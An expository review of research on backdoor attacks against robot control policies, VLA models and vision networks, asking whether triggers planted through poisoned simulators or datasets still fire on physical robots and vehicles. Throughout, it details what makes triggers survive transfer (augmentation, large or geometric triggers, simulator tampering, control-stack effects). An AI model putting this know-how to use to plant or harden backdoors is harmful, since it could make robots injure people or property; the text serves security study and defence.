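# Whether Backdoor Triggers Planted in Simulators and Datasets Fire on Real Robots and Vehicles

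## Backdoors in control policies and the gap between simulator and machine

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small wheeled robot to wait at a model intersection until a second robot had crossed. When they hung a plus-shaped piece of foam in its view, the robot drove forward and hit the second robot.

The response to the foam is a backdoor, which is behaviour hidden in a trained model that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a printed patch, an everyday object or, as in *State Backdoor* (2026), the pose in which a robot arm begins its task. Research on backdoors began with image classifiers, where the harm is a wrong label, but on a robot the wrong output becomes motion. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a 2026 survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues, lists backdoor attacks on a machine's perception of its surroundings,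 its planning and its actions. Much of this work has used only simulators or stored images. Whether the same triggers would fire on a physical machine depends a good deal on how the backdoor got into the model.

### How a policy learns its task

A control policy is a learned function, a = π(o), that maps the sensor readings o at one moment to a motion command a. For the intersection robot, o is a stack of eight depth images of 84 by 84 pixels, in which each pixel records a distance instead of a colour. The command a consists of the target speeds of the left and right wheels.

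Reinforcement learning produces such a function by trial and error. The designer writes a reward, a number that scores each step, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total. At the intersection, the robot earned 200 points for reaching the far side. It lost 100 for a collision and 5 for every step it spent inside the intersection before the other robot had crossed. It learned to wait, without being programmed to, because waiting scored best. Training took two million steps, many of them bad, so it was more practical to do it in a simulator.

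The other common method is imitation. A person steers the robot through the task, software records the sensor readings and the person's actions, and training fits a policy to the recordings. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that the demonstrator can also be a machine, such as a controller too slow to run on the robot itself. The simplest version of imitation, behaviour cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning to adjust π so that the recorded actions are as probable as possible given the recorded observations. Vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, rely heavily on such demonstrations.

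In behaviour cloning, small errors accumulate and carry the robot into states that no demonstration covered, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). A low error on the recordings therefore does not guarantee success on the running robot, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes of imitation in general. The same limit should apply to an attacker's demonstrations. A policy could reproduce the poisoned recordings almost perfectly and still fail to complete the attacker's motion, because its first few wrong moves put the arm in a position the recordings don't cover.

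### How poisoned data ties a trigger to an action

Neither method checks whether its data teach a sensible task, and behaviour cloning even assumes that the expert acts optimally (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). An attacker who controls part of the data can break that assumption by supplying examples that pair a visible trigger with an action the attacker chose.

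Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, explain the outcome as a shortcut. The trigger predicts the target action very well, so the policy learns that link while still mapping ordinary images to ordinary actions as before. Because clean examples do not contain the trigger, one network can usually learn both mappings, but the two can still compete. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), which studies VLA models with only 1% poisoned data, treats the dominance of clean training updates over scarce poisoned ones as a main obstacle to the attack.

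Reinforcement learning has no recorded actions to falsify, so the attacker must make the target action score better than its alternatives whenever the trigger is present. Earlier attacks did this by rewriting the reward. Rathbun and colleagues left the reward unchanged and altered the simulator so that a policy that did not take the target action when the trigger appeared was forced into a period of random motion, which lowers the score in nearly any task. They also proved that if random action is never optimal in the original task, any policy that is optimal in the poisoned simulator is also optimal in the clean one.

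That theorem helps explain why ordinary testing may find nothing wrong with a backdoored policy. But real training only approximates the optimal policy that the theorem describes, and the guarantee that the trigger works covers only triggers as the simulator produces them. No proof covers a real depth camera's image of a piece of foam on a string.

### Three rates and what they count

Zhang and colleagues tested a backdoor on a FANUC industrial arm whose task was to put grey screws in a left-hand container and black screws in a right-hand one. They altered five demonstrations, at a stated ratio of 0.1, which implies fifty in all. The trigger was a common workshop object at the edge of the scene, and it was meant to make the arm drop the black screw while lifting it. They ran the backdoored policy ten times without the trigger and ten times with it.

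| Rate | Definition | FANUC sorting task |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | Share of the training data or training steps that the attacker altered | 5 of 50, or 10% |
| Clean success rate | Share of trials without the trigger in which the backdoored policy completes its proper task | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of triggered trials in which the attacker's chosen behaviour occurs | 9 of 10, or 90% |

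The attack success rate (ASR) counts only runs in which the robot performs the behaviour the attacker chose. If the arm had reached past the black screw and closed on nothing, the run would have failed without counting as a successful attack.

The clean success rate of a backdoored policy needs to be compared with the success rate of an unpoisoned one. All the metrics in the FANUC study are for the backdoored model, so the two clean failures may reflect the poisoning or just the difficulty of the task. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives this comparison for a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot. The unpoisoned policy reached its goal in 91.1% of trials and the backdoored policy in 89.1%.

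Studies also count different things, so some of their percentages cannot be compared. The 10% for the FANUC arm is a share of whole demonstrations, while the 1% that Rathbun and colleagues use at the intersection is the share of simulated states in which the trigger appears. For ASR, Huang and colleagues count trials in which the robot carried out the target behaviour. Rathbun and colleagues instead count single states in which every component of the policy's command lies within 0.2 of the target, on a scale from −1 to 1. A high ASR measured over single states makes a crash likely but does not establish that one would happen, because a crash depends on a run of commands and on where the robot was when they began.

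Sometimes attack success rate (ASR) is not a suitable measure. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) instead measures the angle between the correct direction of travel and the predicted one. The models it studies mark lane boundaries as sets of points, and two outputs can miss the same number of points but send a car in very different directions.

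### What a policy can lose on the way to a machine

Sim-to-real transfer means running on a real machine a policy that was the product of training in a simulator. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that people often run together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. The performance gap is the difference in how well one policy does in the two:

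performance gap = |J(simulator) − J(real world)|

Here J is the policy's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. No simulator closes the reality gap completely, but the performance gap can still be small if the policy tolerates the differences.

Some of the loss comes from the sensors. Simulators built for speed often use an idealized pinhole camera, which leaves out lens flare and the skew that appears when a moving camera reads an image row by row. Many add noise of a fixed strength, whereas real noise changes with light, motion and temperature. These problems affect depth images less than colour images, according to Aljalbout and colleagues, which was an advantage for the intersection robot.

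Simulated motors also tend to respond at once and in exact proportion to the command, while real ones lag, and the manufacturer's own controllers may filter or cap the commands. A real robot may have safety mechanisms, such as virtual walls, that were absent in training. A policy can also reach a high score in simulation by exploiting errors in the simulated physics, and skill gained this way does not transfer to the real machine. Engineers respond by improving the simulator or by making the policy less dependent on the simulator's details, for example through domain randomization, which varies the simulator's appearance, physics or sensors during training.

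When a backdoored policy moves from simulator to machine, it can lose both its ability to perform its proper task and its response to the trigger. The developer works hard to preserve task performance, and the measures taken for that may also help preserve the trigger response, although nobody on the developer's side intends this.

The TurtleBot3 results suggest that good driving on a real robot is a poor guide to whether the trigger works there. Huang and colleagues trained policies in the Gazebo simulator with their own attack and three older ones, then ran them all on the robot. With the older attacks, clean success stayed between 85.6% and 88.7%, but ASR was 21.3%, 34.5% and 57.0%, compared with 83.5% for their own attack. The comparison uses only hardware scores, so it does not show how much ASR each attack lost in transfer. An older attack could have been weak on this task from the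 start.

### Three routes from poisoned data to a machine

Published demonstrations on hardware reach the machine by three routes, and "it works in the real world" means something different in each.

Route (a) starts in a poisoned simulator and ends on a robot, as in the intersection and TurtleBot3 experiments. During training, software produces every image of the trigger, as well as the room and the response of the wheels, and all of these change at once on the robot. This is the only route that crosses a simulator gap, and a success on the robot means that the trigger's effect carried over from simulation. The size of the gap still depends on the test. Rathbun and colleagues built their real rooms to match the simulated ones closely, and their ASR of 92.3% for the intersection task was measured in the simulator.

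Route (b) starts with a digital dataset and ends at a vehicle's camera. Han and colleagues inserted two traffic cones, one upright and one fallen, into stored road images. They poisoned between 20 and 100 of 3,626 training images, or at most about 2.8%, and later placed real cones on roads. The road scenes were already photographs, so only the trigger has to transfer, from an edited image to a physical object recorded by a moving camera in whatever light there is. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, argue that fixed triggers designed on still images work poorly in these conditions because the viewpoint keeps changing and shadows or weather can interfere.

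A vehicle's lane detector is only one part of its driving system, and other software turns the detected lines into steering. A successful attack can therefore mean that the detector drew a wrong boundary on a picture of a real road, or that the vehicle left its path. The second outcome is much stronger evidence of physical harm. Han and colleagues show examples of both, including an unmanned ground vehicle that turned the wrong way and hit roadside trees.

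Route (c) starts with demonstrations recorded on the robot itself, as in the FANUC experiment. The arm, camera and table can be the same in training and testing, and if the trigger object was on the table during recording, even its image needs no conversion. Training and testing conditions may therefore differ very little. In that case, nine successes in ten show that the network learned the link between trigger and motion and that the arm could carry out the motion, but they provide little evidence about whether the backdoor would work with a different camera or in a different factory.

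Attacks can fail even when the gap between training and deployment is small. *AttackVLA* (2025) reports an average ASR of 50% for a targeted attack on a real Franka arm, with clean performance of 60%, and its real-world results were lower than those in simulation. The gap is larger in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, where the attackers optimize the texture, position and size of a three-dimensional trigger using computer renderings, so the trigger must still work as a physical object. *State Backdoor* uses the arm's starting pose as the trigger, which does not depend on lighting or viewpoint, and reports an ASR above 90%.

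An evaluator should not pool the 90% result on the FANUC arm with the 83.5% result on the TurtleBot3, even though the numbers are close. For a policy from an untrusted simulator, the evaluator should base the estimate on the TurtleBot3 figure and give the FANUC figure very little weight.

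## What alters a trigger between the file and the robot's action

The three older attacks on the TurtleBot3 had low ASRs, but one rate per attack does not show where the trigger failed. A trigger that starts as pixels in a training file has to become an object in a room, be captured through a lens and a sensor, and remain recognizable after software has shrunk the image and stacked it with earlier ones. The control stack, the software between policy and motors, can then limit, smooth or block the policy's command, so the trigger has to change that command by enough to still affect the robot's action. The attack fails if any of these steps fails. Small losses also combine, since a network may still respond to a patch that is small or dim but not to one that is both.

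### Making the object and lighting it

Physical realization means turning a trigger that existed only as data into an object or condition that real sensors record. Printing a patch alters it. Inks cannot reproduce every colour that a file can specify, so strong greens and blues come out duller. Thin lines spread into the paper, and glossy paper adds a reflection that moves as the camera moves. An everyday object needs no printing, but the mug or traffic cone in the test may differ in shade, shape or wear from the one in the poisoned images. The effect of these changes depends on what the network learned. If it linked the attacker's action to something broad, such as a large orange shape, a different cone will probably still activate the backdoor, whereas a backdoor that depends on exact pixel values can fail once the trigger is printed.

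Lighting also changes how the trigger appears to the camera. For a matte surface, recorded brightness is roughly the product of the share of light the surface reflects, the light falling on it, and the camera's exposure. When a whole room gets darker, the trigger and its surroundings darken together, and automatic exposure corrects much of the change. Uneven light distorts the trigger more. A shadow across half a patch creates an edge that the pattern never had in training, and a bright window behind the trigger makes the camera shorten its exposure, which can leave the trigger nearly black. The trigger's recorded colour therefore depends partly on what else is in view, and pasting a patch into an image does not reproduce this effect.

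### Viewpoint and distance

The pinhole model of a camera gives the size of an object in the image:

pixel width = focal length in pixels × object width / distance

The focal length in pixels follows from the image width and the field of view. With an assumed field of view of 60 degrees, the intersection robot's 84-pixel-wide image has a focal length of 42 / tan(30°), or about 73 pixels. A square patch 20 cm wide then appears at these sizes:

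| Distance | Width in the image | Pixels covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 14.5 pixels | about 210 |
| 2 m | 7.3 pixels | about 53 |
| 3 m | 4.8 pixels | about 24 |
| 5 m | 2.9 pixels | about 8 |

Details inside the patch shrink in the same proportion. If the patch shows a plus sign whose arms are a third as wide as the patch, each arm is nearly five pixels thick at 1 m, about 1.6 pixels at 3 m and less than one pixel at 5 m. Little of the shape remains at 5 m.

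A flat patch also looks narrower from the side. At 60 degrees from head-on, it looks half as wide but just as tall, so a square becomes a tall rectangle. A solid object keeps more of its apparent size, but its outline changes, as a mug's does when its handle is hidden.

In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much a trigger's size and position matter to an object detector, a network that locates and names the objects in an image. They trained the detector on 640-pixel images with a 50-pixel patch in the top left corner. When they pasted the patch into test images at the same size and place, ASR was 87%. It fell below 10% when they shrank the patch to 10 pixels, which by the pinhole formula equals moving it five times as far away. Enlarging it to 100 pixels, which equals halving the distance, lowered ASR only to about 70%. However, when they added the patch's values to the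 image instead of replacing the pixels underneath, enlarging the patch cut ASR from 76% to about 30%.

Position mattered even more. In the same study, a basic attack with a fixed patch had an ASR of 85% at the trained position but averaged 4% across positions throughout the image. Liu and colleagues therefore built their attack by pasting photographs of a mug, taken from several angles, into training images at many sizes and positions. They report a large gain in average ASR across positions, with 30% to 70% of the training images poisoned.

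Evidence on a robot policy is more favourable to the attacker, at least in simulation. *FlowHijack* (2026) tests a backdoored VLA model whose trigger is an upside-down cup. ASR stayed above 95% when the cup was between half and twice its normal size, and fell to 21% when it was 1% of that size. Halving an object's size reduces its width in the image as much as doubling its distance, so the result covers a fourfold range of distance. But the 20 cm patch looks only a third as wide at 3 m as at 1 m, and a third falls between the two smallest sizes tested. Shrinking the cup in a simulator also doesn't blur it, whereas a distant cup seen by a moving camera is usually less sharp.

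### Occlusion, blur, noise and downsampling

Occlusion is common on robots because the robot's own body can block the camera's view. An arm reaching across a table can hide a trigger from a fixed camera just when the attacker's action is due. If the trigger is only partly hidden, the effect depends on which part stays visible. A bandana is still recognizable when half of it is covered, whereas the visible half of a specific pattern may match nothing in the training data.

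Motion blur depends on how far the image moves while the sensor collects light. A robot turning at 60 degrees per second rotates 1.2 degrees during an exposure of one fiftieth of a second, which shifts the 84-pixel image by about 1.5 pixels. That is a tenth of the patch's width at 1 m and almost a third at 3 m. Dim rooms make the blur worse because the camera lengthens its exposure. They also make the image noisier, so a test in low light changes at least three things at once.

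Most cameras record images much wider than 84 pixels, which software then shrinks. When it shrinks an image from 640 pixels wide to 84, each final pixel replaces about 58 original ones. If the software averages those pixels, noise that is independent between pixels falls by a factor of nearly eight, and any pattern finer than one final pixel disappears. If it keeps one and discards the rest, the noise stays and thin lines flicker as the robot moves. A simulator that renders the 84-pixel image directly skips this step, so its training images show neither effect.

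### Colour cameras and depth cameras

A depth camera cannot detect the colours of a printed patch or distinguish a flat poster from the wall behind it. A trigger for such a camera therefore has to differ from its surroundings in shape or distance. The plus-shaped foam at the model intersection met this requirement because it hung in the open.

Ordinary changes in room light and colour matter much less to a depth camera, but it has faults of its own. A stereo camera, one common type, compares the views from two lenses and calculates distance from the shift between them. Its error grows with the square of the distance:

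depth error ≈ distance² × matching error in pixels / (focal length in pixels × spacing of the lenses)

For a stereo camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, lenses 5 cm apart and a matching error of a tenth of a pixel, the depth error is about 3 mm at 1 m and 3 cm at 3 m. Foam 2 cm thick and glued to a wall would be hard to separate from the noise at 3 m, but the same foam a metre in front of the wall would stand out.

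Depth images also contain holes. Black, shiny or transparent surfaces may return too little usable light, and sunlight can swamp the infrared light that many depth cameras project. Some cameras record a missing value as zero, which is also the value for a point at zero distance from the lens. A hole can break up a trigger's outline, or happen to resemble a trigger and set off the attacker's action when no trigger is there. A printed pattern can also change the quality of the depth reading of the surface it is on, because a stereo camera without a projector needs visible texture to match its two views.

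### From the image to the motors

A stack of recent images, such as the intersection robot's eight, gives a policy information about motion. When a trigger first comes into view, it appears in only one of the eight images, and it takes seven more steps to fill the stack. If every poisoned example showed the trigger in all eight, the network has not been trained on the trigger in a partly filled stack and may respond late or not at all. Blur and occlusion can keep producing partly filled stacks for as long as the trigger is in view. If the real camera delivers images more slowly than the simulator did, the trigger also moves further between one image and the next.

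A robot may also combine its camera with other sensors, such as a laser scanner. A thin printed patch changes the camera image but hardly changes the distances the scanner measures, so the real readings match the poisoned ones if the attacker altered only camera data. A solid object shows up in both sensors. If the attacker pasted it into the camera data alone, the network receives a combination that its training data lacked. Some systems check one sensor against another before they act on an obstacle, and such a check could discard an object that only the camera detected.

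The policy then computes its command from the whole input, including the floor, walls and lighting around the trigger. These differ from the training images and can strengthen or weaken the policy's response, even when the camera records the trigger perfectly.

Whatever command results must still pass through the control stack. Suppose this software smooths speed by the following rule:

new speed = 0.8 × previous speed + 0.2 × policy's command

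One triggered command moves the speed a fifth of the way to the attacker's target. Five in a row close 67% of the gap, and ten close 89%. If the policy responds to the trigger only in scattered single frames, the robot's path barely changes. Caps on acceleration have a similar effect, and a collision monitor may block a forward command. The backdoor has then fired but the robot stands still, so an observer who watches only the robot would record a failed attack. The protection this gives depends on the attacker's goal. A safety layer may block a command to drive into an obstacle, but almost any safety layer will let a command to stop through, because stopping is usually what the layer itself would do.

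### Evidence from photographs of triggers

Researchers first studied most of these effects on networks that analyse one image at a time. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) poisoned a traffic-sign detector so that it labelled a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sign carried a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. With digitally added squares, this worked on 90.3% of stop signs. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Because that figure is the network's score for a single picture, the experiment shows that a paper trigger can work after purely digital poisoning, but not how often it does. In the poisoned images, the researchers had scaled the square to the size of each sign but could not tilt it to match the sign, because the dataset did not record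 angles.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) used 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, taken indoors and outdoors. In 2,670 of them, the volunteer wore one of seven triggers: dot stickers, sunglasses, two kinds of temporary tattoo, white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings. At a poisoning rate of 25%, every trigger except the earrings had an attack success rate of 98% to 100% on one face recognition network. On two other networks, the lowest rate among those six triggers was 81%, for white tape. The earrings did much worse, with 58% to 85% across the three networks.

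The earrings failed because of their position. Face recognition networks rely mainly on the centre of the face, and moving the earrings there raised ASR from 69% to 99%. Moving sunglasses off the face lowered it from 99% to 81%. A control policy could have similar blind areas, for example at the edges of a road image, although the FANUC arm's trigger worked from the edge of the scene. Wenger and colleagues also trained networks on faces with sunglasses or a bandana added by software. The real objects then activated these backdoors about as often as the edited images did, so switching from an edited image to a real object need not lower ASR much when the object is large and well placed.

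Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, found a far more fragile trigger. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, and poisoned a quarter of the training set with a three-pixel square near the bottom right corner. Moving the square in the test images by two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image width, cut ASR from 100% to below 50%. A turn of just over six degrees shifts the 84-pixel robot camera's picture by about eight pixels, or a tenth of its width. ASR also fell sharply when they darkened the grey part of the square, but not when they brightened it.

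Changes to the whole image had the same effect when they moved the trigger. On one network, flipping each test image from left to right reduced ASR from 100% to 1.1%, and shrinking it by four pixels and padding the edges reduced ASR to 1.6%. Li and colleagues then used trigger augmentation, which varies the trigger's appearance or position in the poisoned data. They randomly flipped and shrank the training images, and ASR returned to 100% under both changes. ASR dropped steeply again when the test images shrank by more than the four pixels used in training. They also printed some triggered images and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary backdoor failed on these photographs, while the augmented one succeeded on all those shown in the paper. The shorter workshop version, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), reports the same contrast. Both papers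 rely on a handful of pictures and give no physical success rate.

Noise had little effect on the trigger. At the strongest noise for which Li and colleagues report figures, accuracy on clean images fell from 94.1% to 36.4%, while the ASR of the simple patch stayed at 100%. Changing the brightness of the whole image by up to 40% did not lower the ASR either. Darkening only the square did more damage because a change to the whole image preserves much of the contrast between the square and its surroundings. When Wenger and colleagues added blur, compression and noise to their test photographs, the ASR of the two larger objects, the sunglasses and the bandana, stayed high even where ordinary accuracy visibly fell. A poor camera may therefore ruin the robot's performance on its proper task before it disables the trigger. However, both studies added these faults in software, and real low light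 combines noise with blur and uneven shadow.

In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, Xue, He and colleagues (2021) measured physical success rates by photographing a person with triggers attached to the face, under ideal ("simple") and difficult ("complex") conditions. They took 20 photographs per setting and used five separately trained networks. In a randomly chosen half of the training passes, they altered the scale, angle, rotation, brightness and noise of the poisoned faces.

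| Trigger (Xue and colleagues) | Simple, no augmentation | Complex, no augmentation | Simple, augmented | Complex, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cm black square, forehead | 91% | 5% | 99% | 78% |
| Black triangle | 96% | 11% | 97% | 82% |
| Black-framed glasses | 96% | 9% | 100% | 79% |
| 6 cm black square, chin | 87% | 10% | 97% | 75% |

The columns without augmentation are strong evidence against testing a trigger only in good conditions, but we can't tell from them what caused the loss, because the complex setting combines several difficulties. The augmentation also covered only a modest range of distances. It scaled faces by factors of 0.8 to 1.2, which by the pinhole formula corresponds to about 0.8 to 1.25 times the original distance.

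Glasses scored 9% under complex conditions here, while sunglasses scored 94% or more in the 2020 study. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to the test photographs. They argue that Wenger and colleagues had people face the camera at a suitable distance and tested on pictures very similar to the poisoned ones. This probably explains much of the difference, because the earlier study drew its training and test pictures from one collection. Its training software also rotated images, including the poisoned ones, by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to a tenth of their width. This is a routine way to get more from a small dataset, and it added some variation to the trigger without the attacker having to arrange it.

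Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BATT*, used a change of viewpoint as the trigger. They rotated 5% of the training images by 16 degrees and gave them the attacker's label, then rotated the rest by random angles of up to 10 degrees and kept the correct labels. The attack success rate on a traffic-sign dataset was 99.97%. When they photographed real signs with a phone, the model classified every picture at the chosen angle as a 30 speed limit and classified pictures at the other angles correctly. Nearby angles sometimes activated the backdoor too. On a robot, a slipped camera or sloping ground could therefore activate such a backdoor by accident, and trials with a level camera would not reveal it.

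*BadCLIP++* (2026) describes tests of printed stickers under a wider range of conditions than earlier work, on models that match images to text. The stickers were bent, rotated, partly covered and photographed at different distances and in different light. In the paper's example images, older attacks weakened sharply when a sticker turned or moved away from the centre, while the new attack remained effective, but the paper gives no numbers for this comparison.

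Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, chose a trigger that depends much less on colour or texture. The trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead, and it relies on the position of the person relative to the umbrella. They relabelled 1,779 of 118,287 existing images without altering the images themselves, then filmed real people with umbrellas at distances from 1 to 17 m, from all sides, and in light from indoor to strong sun. They report an ASR above 97%. This would be expected given the path from object to image, since the relation between two large objects survives many changes that would spoil a small pattern.

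All of these tests start with a known trigger, but someone who receives a suspect model has to find the trigger first. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a method for finding triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The method's top five candidates included the right object 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

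### Why these results carry over only partly to a policy

A slightly weakened trigger often still makes a classifier output the attacker's label, but it can make a control policy output a wheel speed halfway between the proper command and the attacker's. Under the 0.2 tolerance used at the model intersection, that response would usually count as a failed attack, even if it took the robot off course.

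A policy also receives a long series of similar images. Suppose it responds to the trigger in half of all images, and a crash requires ten responses in a row. If the responses were independent, the chance of a crash in ten images would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If the conditions of the run determined whether the trigger worked in all ten images or in none, the chance would be 50%. If one response in ten images were enough, the same two assumptions would give 99.9% and 50%. Real runs lie between these extremes, because neighbouring images share the same print, light and approximate viewpoint, while noise and some of the blur vary. The ASR over separate photographs therefore does not determine the ASR over runs, even for the same network and trigger.

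The 17,100 frames that Zhao and colleagues filmed come from nine videos at 60 frames per second, less than five minutes of footage. Because many of the frames are similar, an ASR over them is much less precise than one from 17,100 separate trials would be.

Finally, a robot's actions change what its camera records next. A robot that drives towards the 20 cm patch at 20 cm per second goes from 3 m away to 1 m away in ten seconds, and the patch grows from under 5 pixels to 14.5. A trigger that is too small to fire at the start of a run can therefore fire later in the run. If the attacker's action turns the robot away, the trigger can leave the image, and the policy may return to its proper task after a brief swerve. Photographs taken from fixed positions don't capture either effect.

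## When domain randomization preserves a trigger and when it weakens one

As part of their attack, Li and colleagues randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images during training, which made printed triggers work in photographs. A developer who trains a robot policy in a simulator also varies the images, but does so to make the policy work in a real room that the simulator can't copy exactly. This variation may strengthen a hidden backdoor, weaken it or make little difference, depending mainly on whether the trigger changes along with the scene.

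### Training on many versions of a scene

A simulator needs a value for everything it draws or computes, from the colour of the walls and the height of the camera to the friction of the floor. Call one full set of these values ξ. Without domain randomization, the developer picks one ξ and trains on it. With domain randomization, the software draws a new ξ from a chosen distribution, usually at the start of each attempt at the task. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, write the quantity that training minimizes as

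loss = E_ξ [ E_x [ ℓ(f(x), y) ] ]

Here x is an image from scene ξ, f(x) is the policy's output, y is the correct action, and ℓ is a penalty for the difference between f(x) and y. E_ξ is the average over scenes, and E_x is the average over images within a scene. Training therefore favours a policy that does well on average, even if another policy would do better in a particular scene.

Domain randomization depends on the real world falling within the range of simulated ones. Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, write this condition as P(ξ_real) > 0. Any exact value of a continuous quantity, such as lamp brightness, has probability zero, so they instead require a positive probability of drawing values so close to the real ones that no policy's performance changes much. The simulated scenes need not look realistic if they vary widely enough to include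 the real one.

Developers don't know in advance which randomization settings will work, so they usually adjust them by trial and error. For a single grasping task, Leibovich and colleagues trained 60 policies under 20 settings and spent more than 130 hours evaluating policies on a real arm. A backdoor result from one setting may therefore not hold under another, even for the same robot and task.

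### Which variations help ordinary policies

Jin and colleagues measured the effect of five kinds of variation in more than 10,000 real trials with a two-armed robot. They trained a VLA model on 100 simulated demonstrations for each of five tasks, such as stacking bowls and picking up two bottles, and used no real training data. In the real tests they changed the tablecloth, the lighting, the objects and their positions. Averaging their results over the five tasks gives these success rates:

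| What varied during training | Average success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Wall and table textures | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| Table height, camera position and textures | 34.2% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Varying table height and camera position, which changes the geometry of the scene, helped most. Jin and colleagues suggest that such variation ties the policy's movements more closely to its visual input. These results are averages, and tasks differed widely. With all five variations, the robot stacked the bowls in 63.1% of trials but completed the hammer task in only 11.5%.

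They also compared drawing new values once per attempt with drawing them at every simulation step. Drawing them at every step raised average success from 20.8% to 26.7% for camera position and from 15.4% to 21.0% for textures, but only from 12.9% to 13.7% for lighting.

The type of variation that matters most can differ between robots. *VLK* (2026) tests a walking humanoid in a simulated laboratory with changing light and camera positions. The robot succeeded in 41% of trials after training without variation, 48% after camera variation, 87% after lighting variation and 90% after both. Lighting variation helped much more than camera variation, but the trials were run in simulation, not on hardware.

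*AffordSim* (2026) agrees better with Jin and colleagues. It tested a real robot arm on putting a banana on a plate, and the best policy succeeded in five of ten trials after training with varied backgrounds, object positions and lighting. Successes fell to one without the position changes, three without the background changes and four without the lighting changes. With only ten trials per setting, only the drop from removing position changes is large enough to take seriously.

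A policy can also transfer without randomization. In the study by Jin and colleagues, reinforcement learning in an unvaried simulator raised the average real-world success rate from 5.6% to 33.4%, and adding randomization raised it to 42.8%. Good performance on hardware doesn't show that a policy's training included much variation, so an evaluator has to ask the developer.

### What theory says about the range

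Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, prove that domain randomization works under certain conditions. They treat the simulator as a set of possible worlds that differ in hidden physical properties such as friction, and assume that the real world is one of them. They study the policy with the highest average reward across these worlds. This policy's gap is how much less reward it earns in the real world than the best policy for the real world would.

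For a finite number of worlds, they show that the gap grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer. The result requires a policy with memory, because the policy must infer from early experience which world it is in. The intersection robot's stack of eight images is a very short memory, and the TurtleBot3 policy acted on a single colour image and laser scan.

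When the worlds form a continuous range, the proof uses a bound of this form:

gap ≤ C / ν + L × ε

Here ν is the probability of drawing a world within distance ε of the real one, and L describes how quickly the policy's reward changes with that distance. C is the largest loss that some comparison policy suffers in any of the worlds. The first term comes from an argument about averages. The randomized policy does at least as well on average as the comparison policy, so its average loss is at most C. No loss is negative, so worlds that make up a share ν of the total can have an average loss of at most C / ν.

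A wider randomization range can include real conditions that a narrower one misses, but it also lowers ν, because a smaller share of the training is close to those conditions. Results in *AffordSim* are consistent with this trade-off. The real banana always lay within a 10 cm window. Success was 30% when the simulated positions covered the same window, 50% when they covered 20 cm and 40% when they covered 30 cm. The number of demonstrations grew with the window's area, from 300 to 2,700, so about the same number should have fallen inside the real window in each case, but at 30 cm they made up only about a ninth of the training set. The fall from 50% to 40% is again a difference of only one trial.

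An attacker can also move the whole simulated range away from reality. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie*, altered the hidden shape that a simulator uses to calculate contact with an object and left the visible shape unchanged. Policies trained with these objects did well in the simulator, but on real hardware their success dropped by an average of 61.7 percentage points across three objects. This attack has no trigger, so it has no ASR. The result suggests that varying friction or lighting around a false shape won't help unless the range also includes the true shape.

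### Adding the trigger to the objective

A backdoored policy has to satisfy two demands at once, and its training objective therefore has two parts:

loss = E_ξ [ ℓ(π(o), a_correct) ] + λ × E_ξ E_τ [ ℓ(π(τ(o)), a_target) ]

The first part is the ordinary loss averaged over scenes, where o is the policy's input in scene ξ. In the second part, τ(o) is that input with the trigger added, a_target is the action the attacker wants the policy to take, and the average is over both scenes and appearances of the trigger. The weight λ reflects how many poisoned examples there are and how strongly each one counts.

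*Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses an objective of this form for image classifiers. A small network learns to output zero on clean images and a fixed value on triggered ones, while the trigger varies in brightness, position, rotation, perspective and size. Huang and colleagues likewise penalized the squared difference between the TurtleBot3's commanded speeds and the attacker's, but used reinforcement learning for the clean part of training.

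The developer normally controls scene randomization, which changes ξ in the formula, while the attacker controls trigger augmentation, which changes τ. An attacker who supplies the simulator may influence both, and Rathbun and colleagues point out that randomization can make tampering with a simulator harder to notice.

The same scene randomization settings can have opposite effects on two backdoors, depending on how the trigger is added. If the trigger is an object inside the simulated room, moving the camera changes its size and angle in the image, and moving a lamp changes its shading. If software pastes a patch into the finished image, the patch stays the same while the room around it changes.

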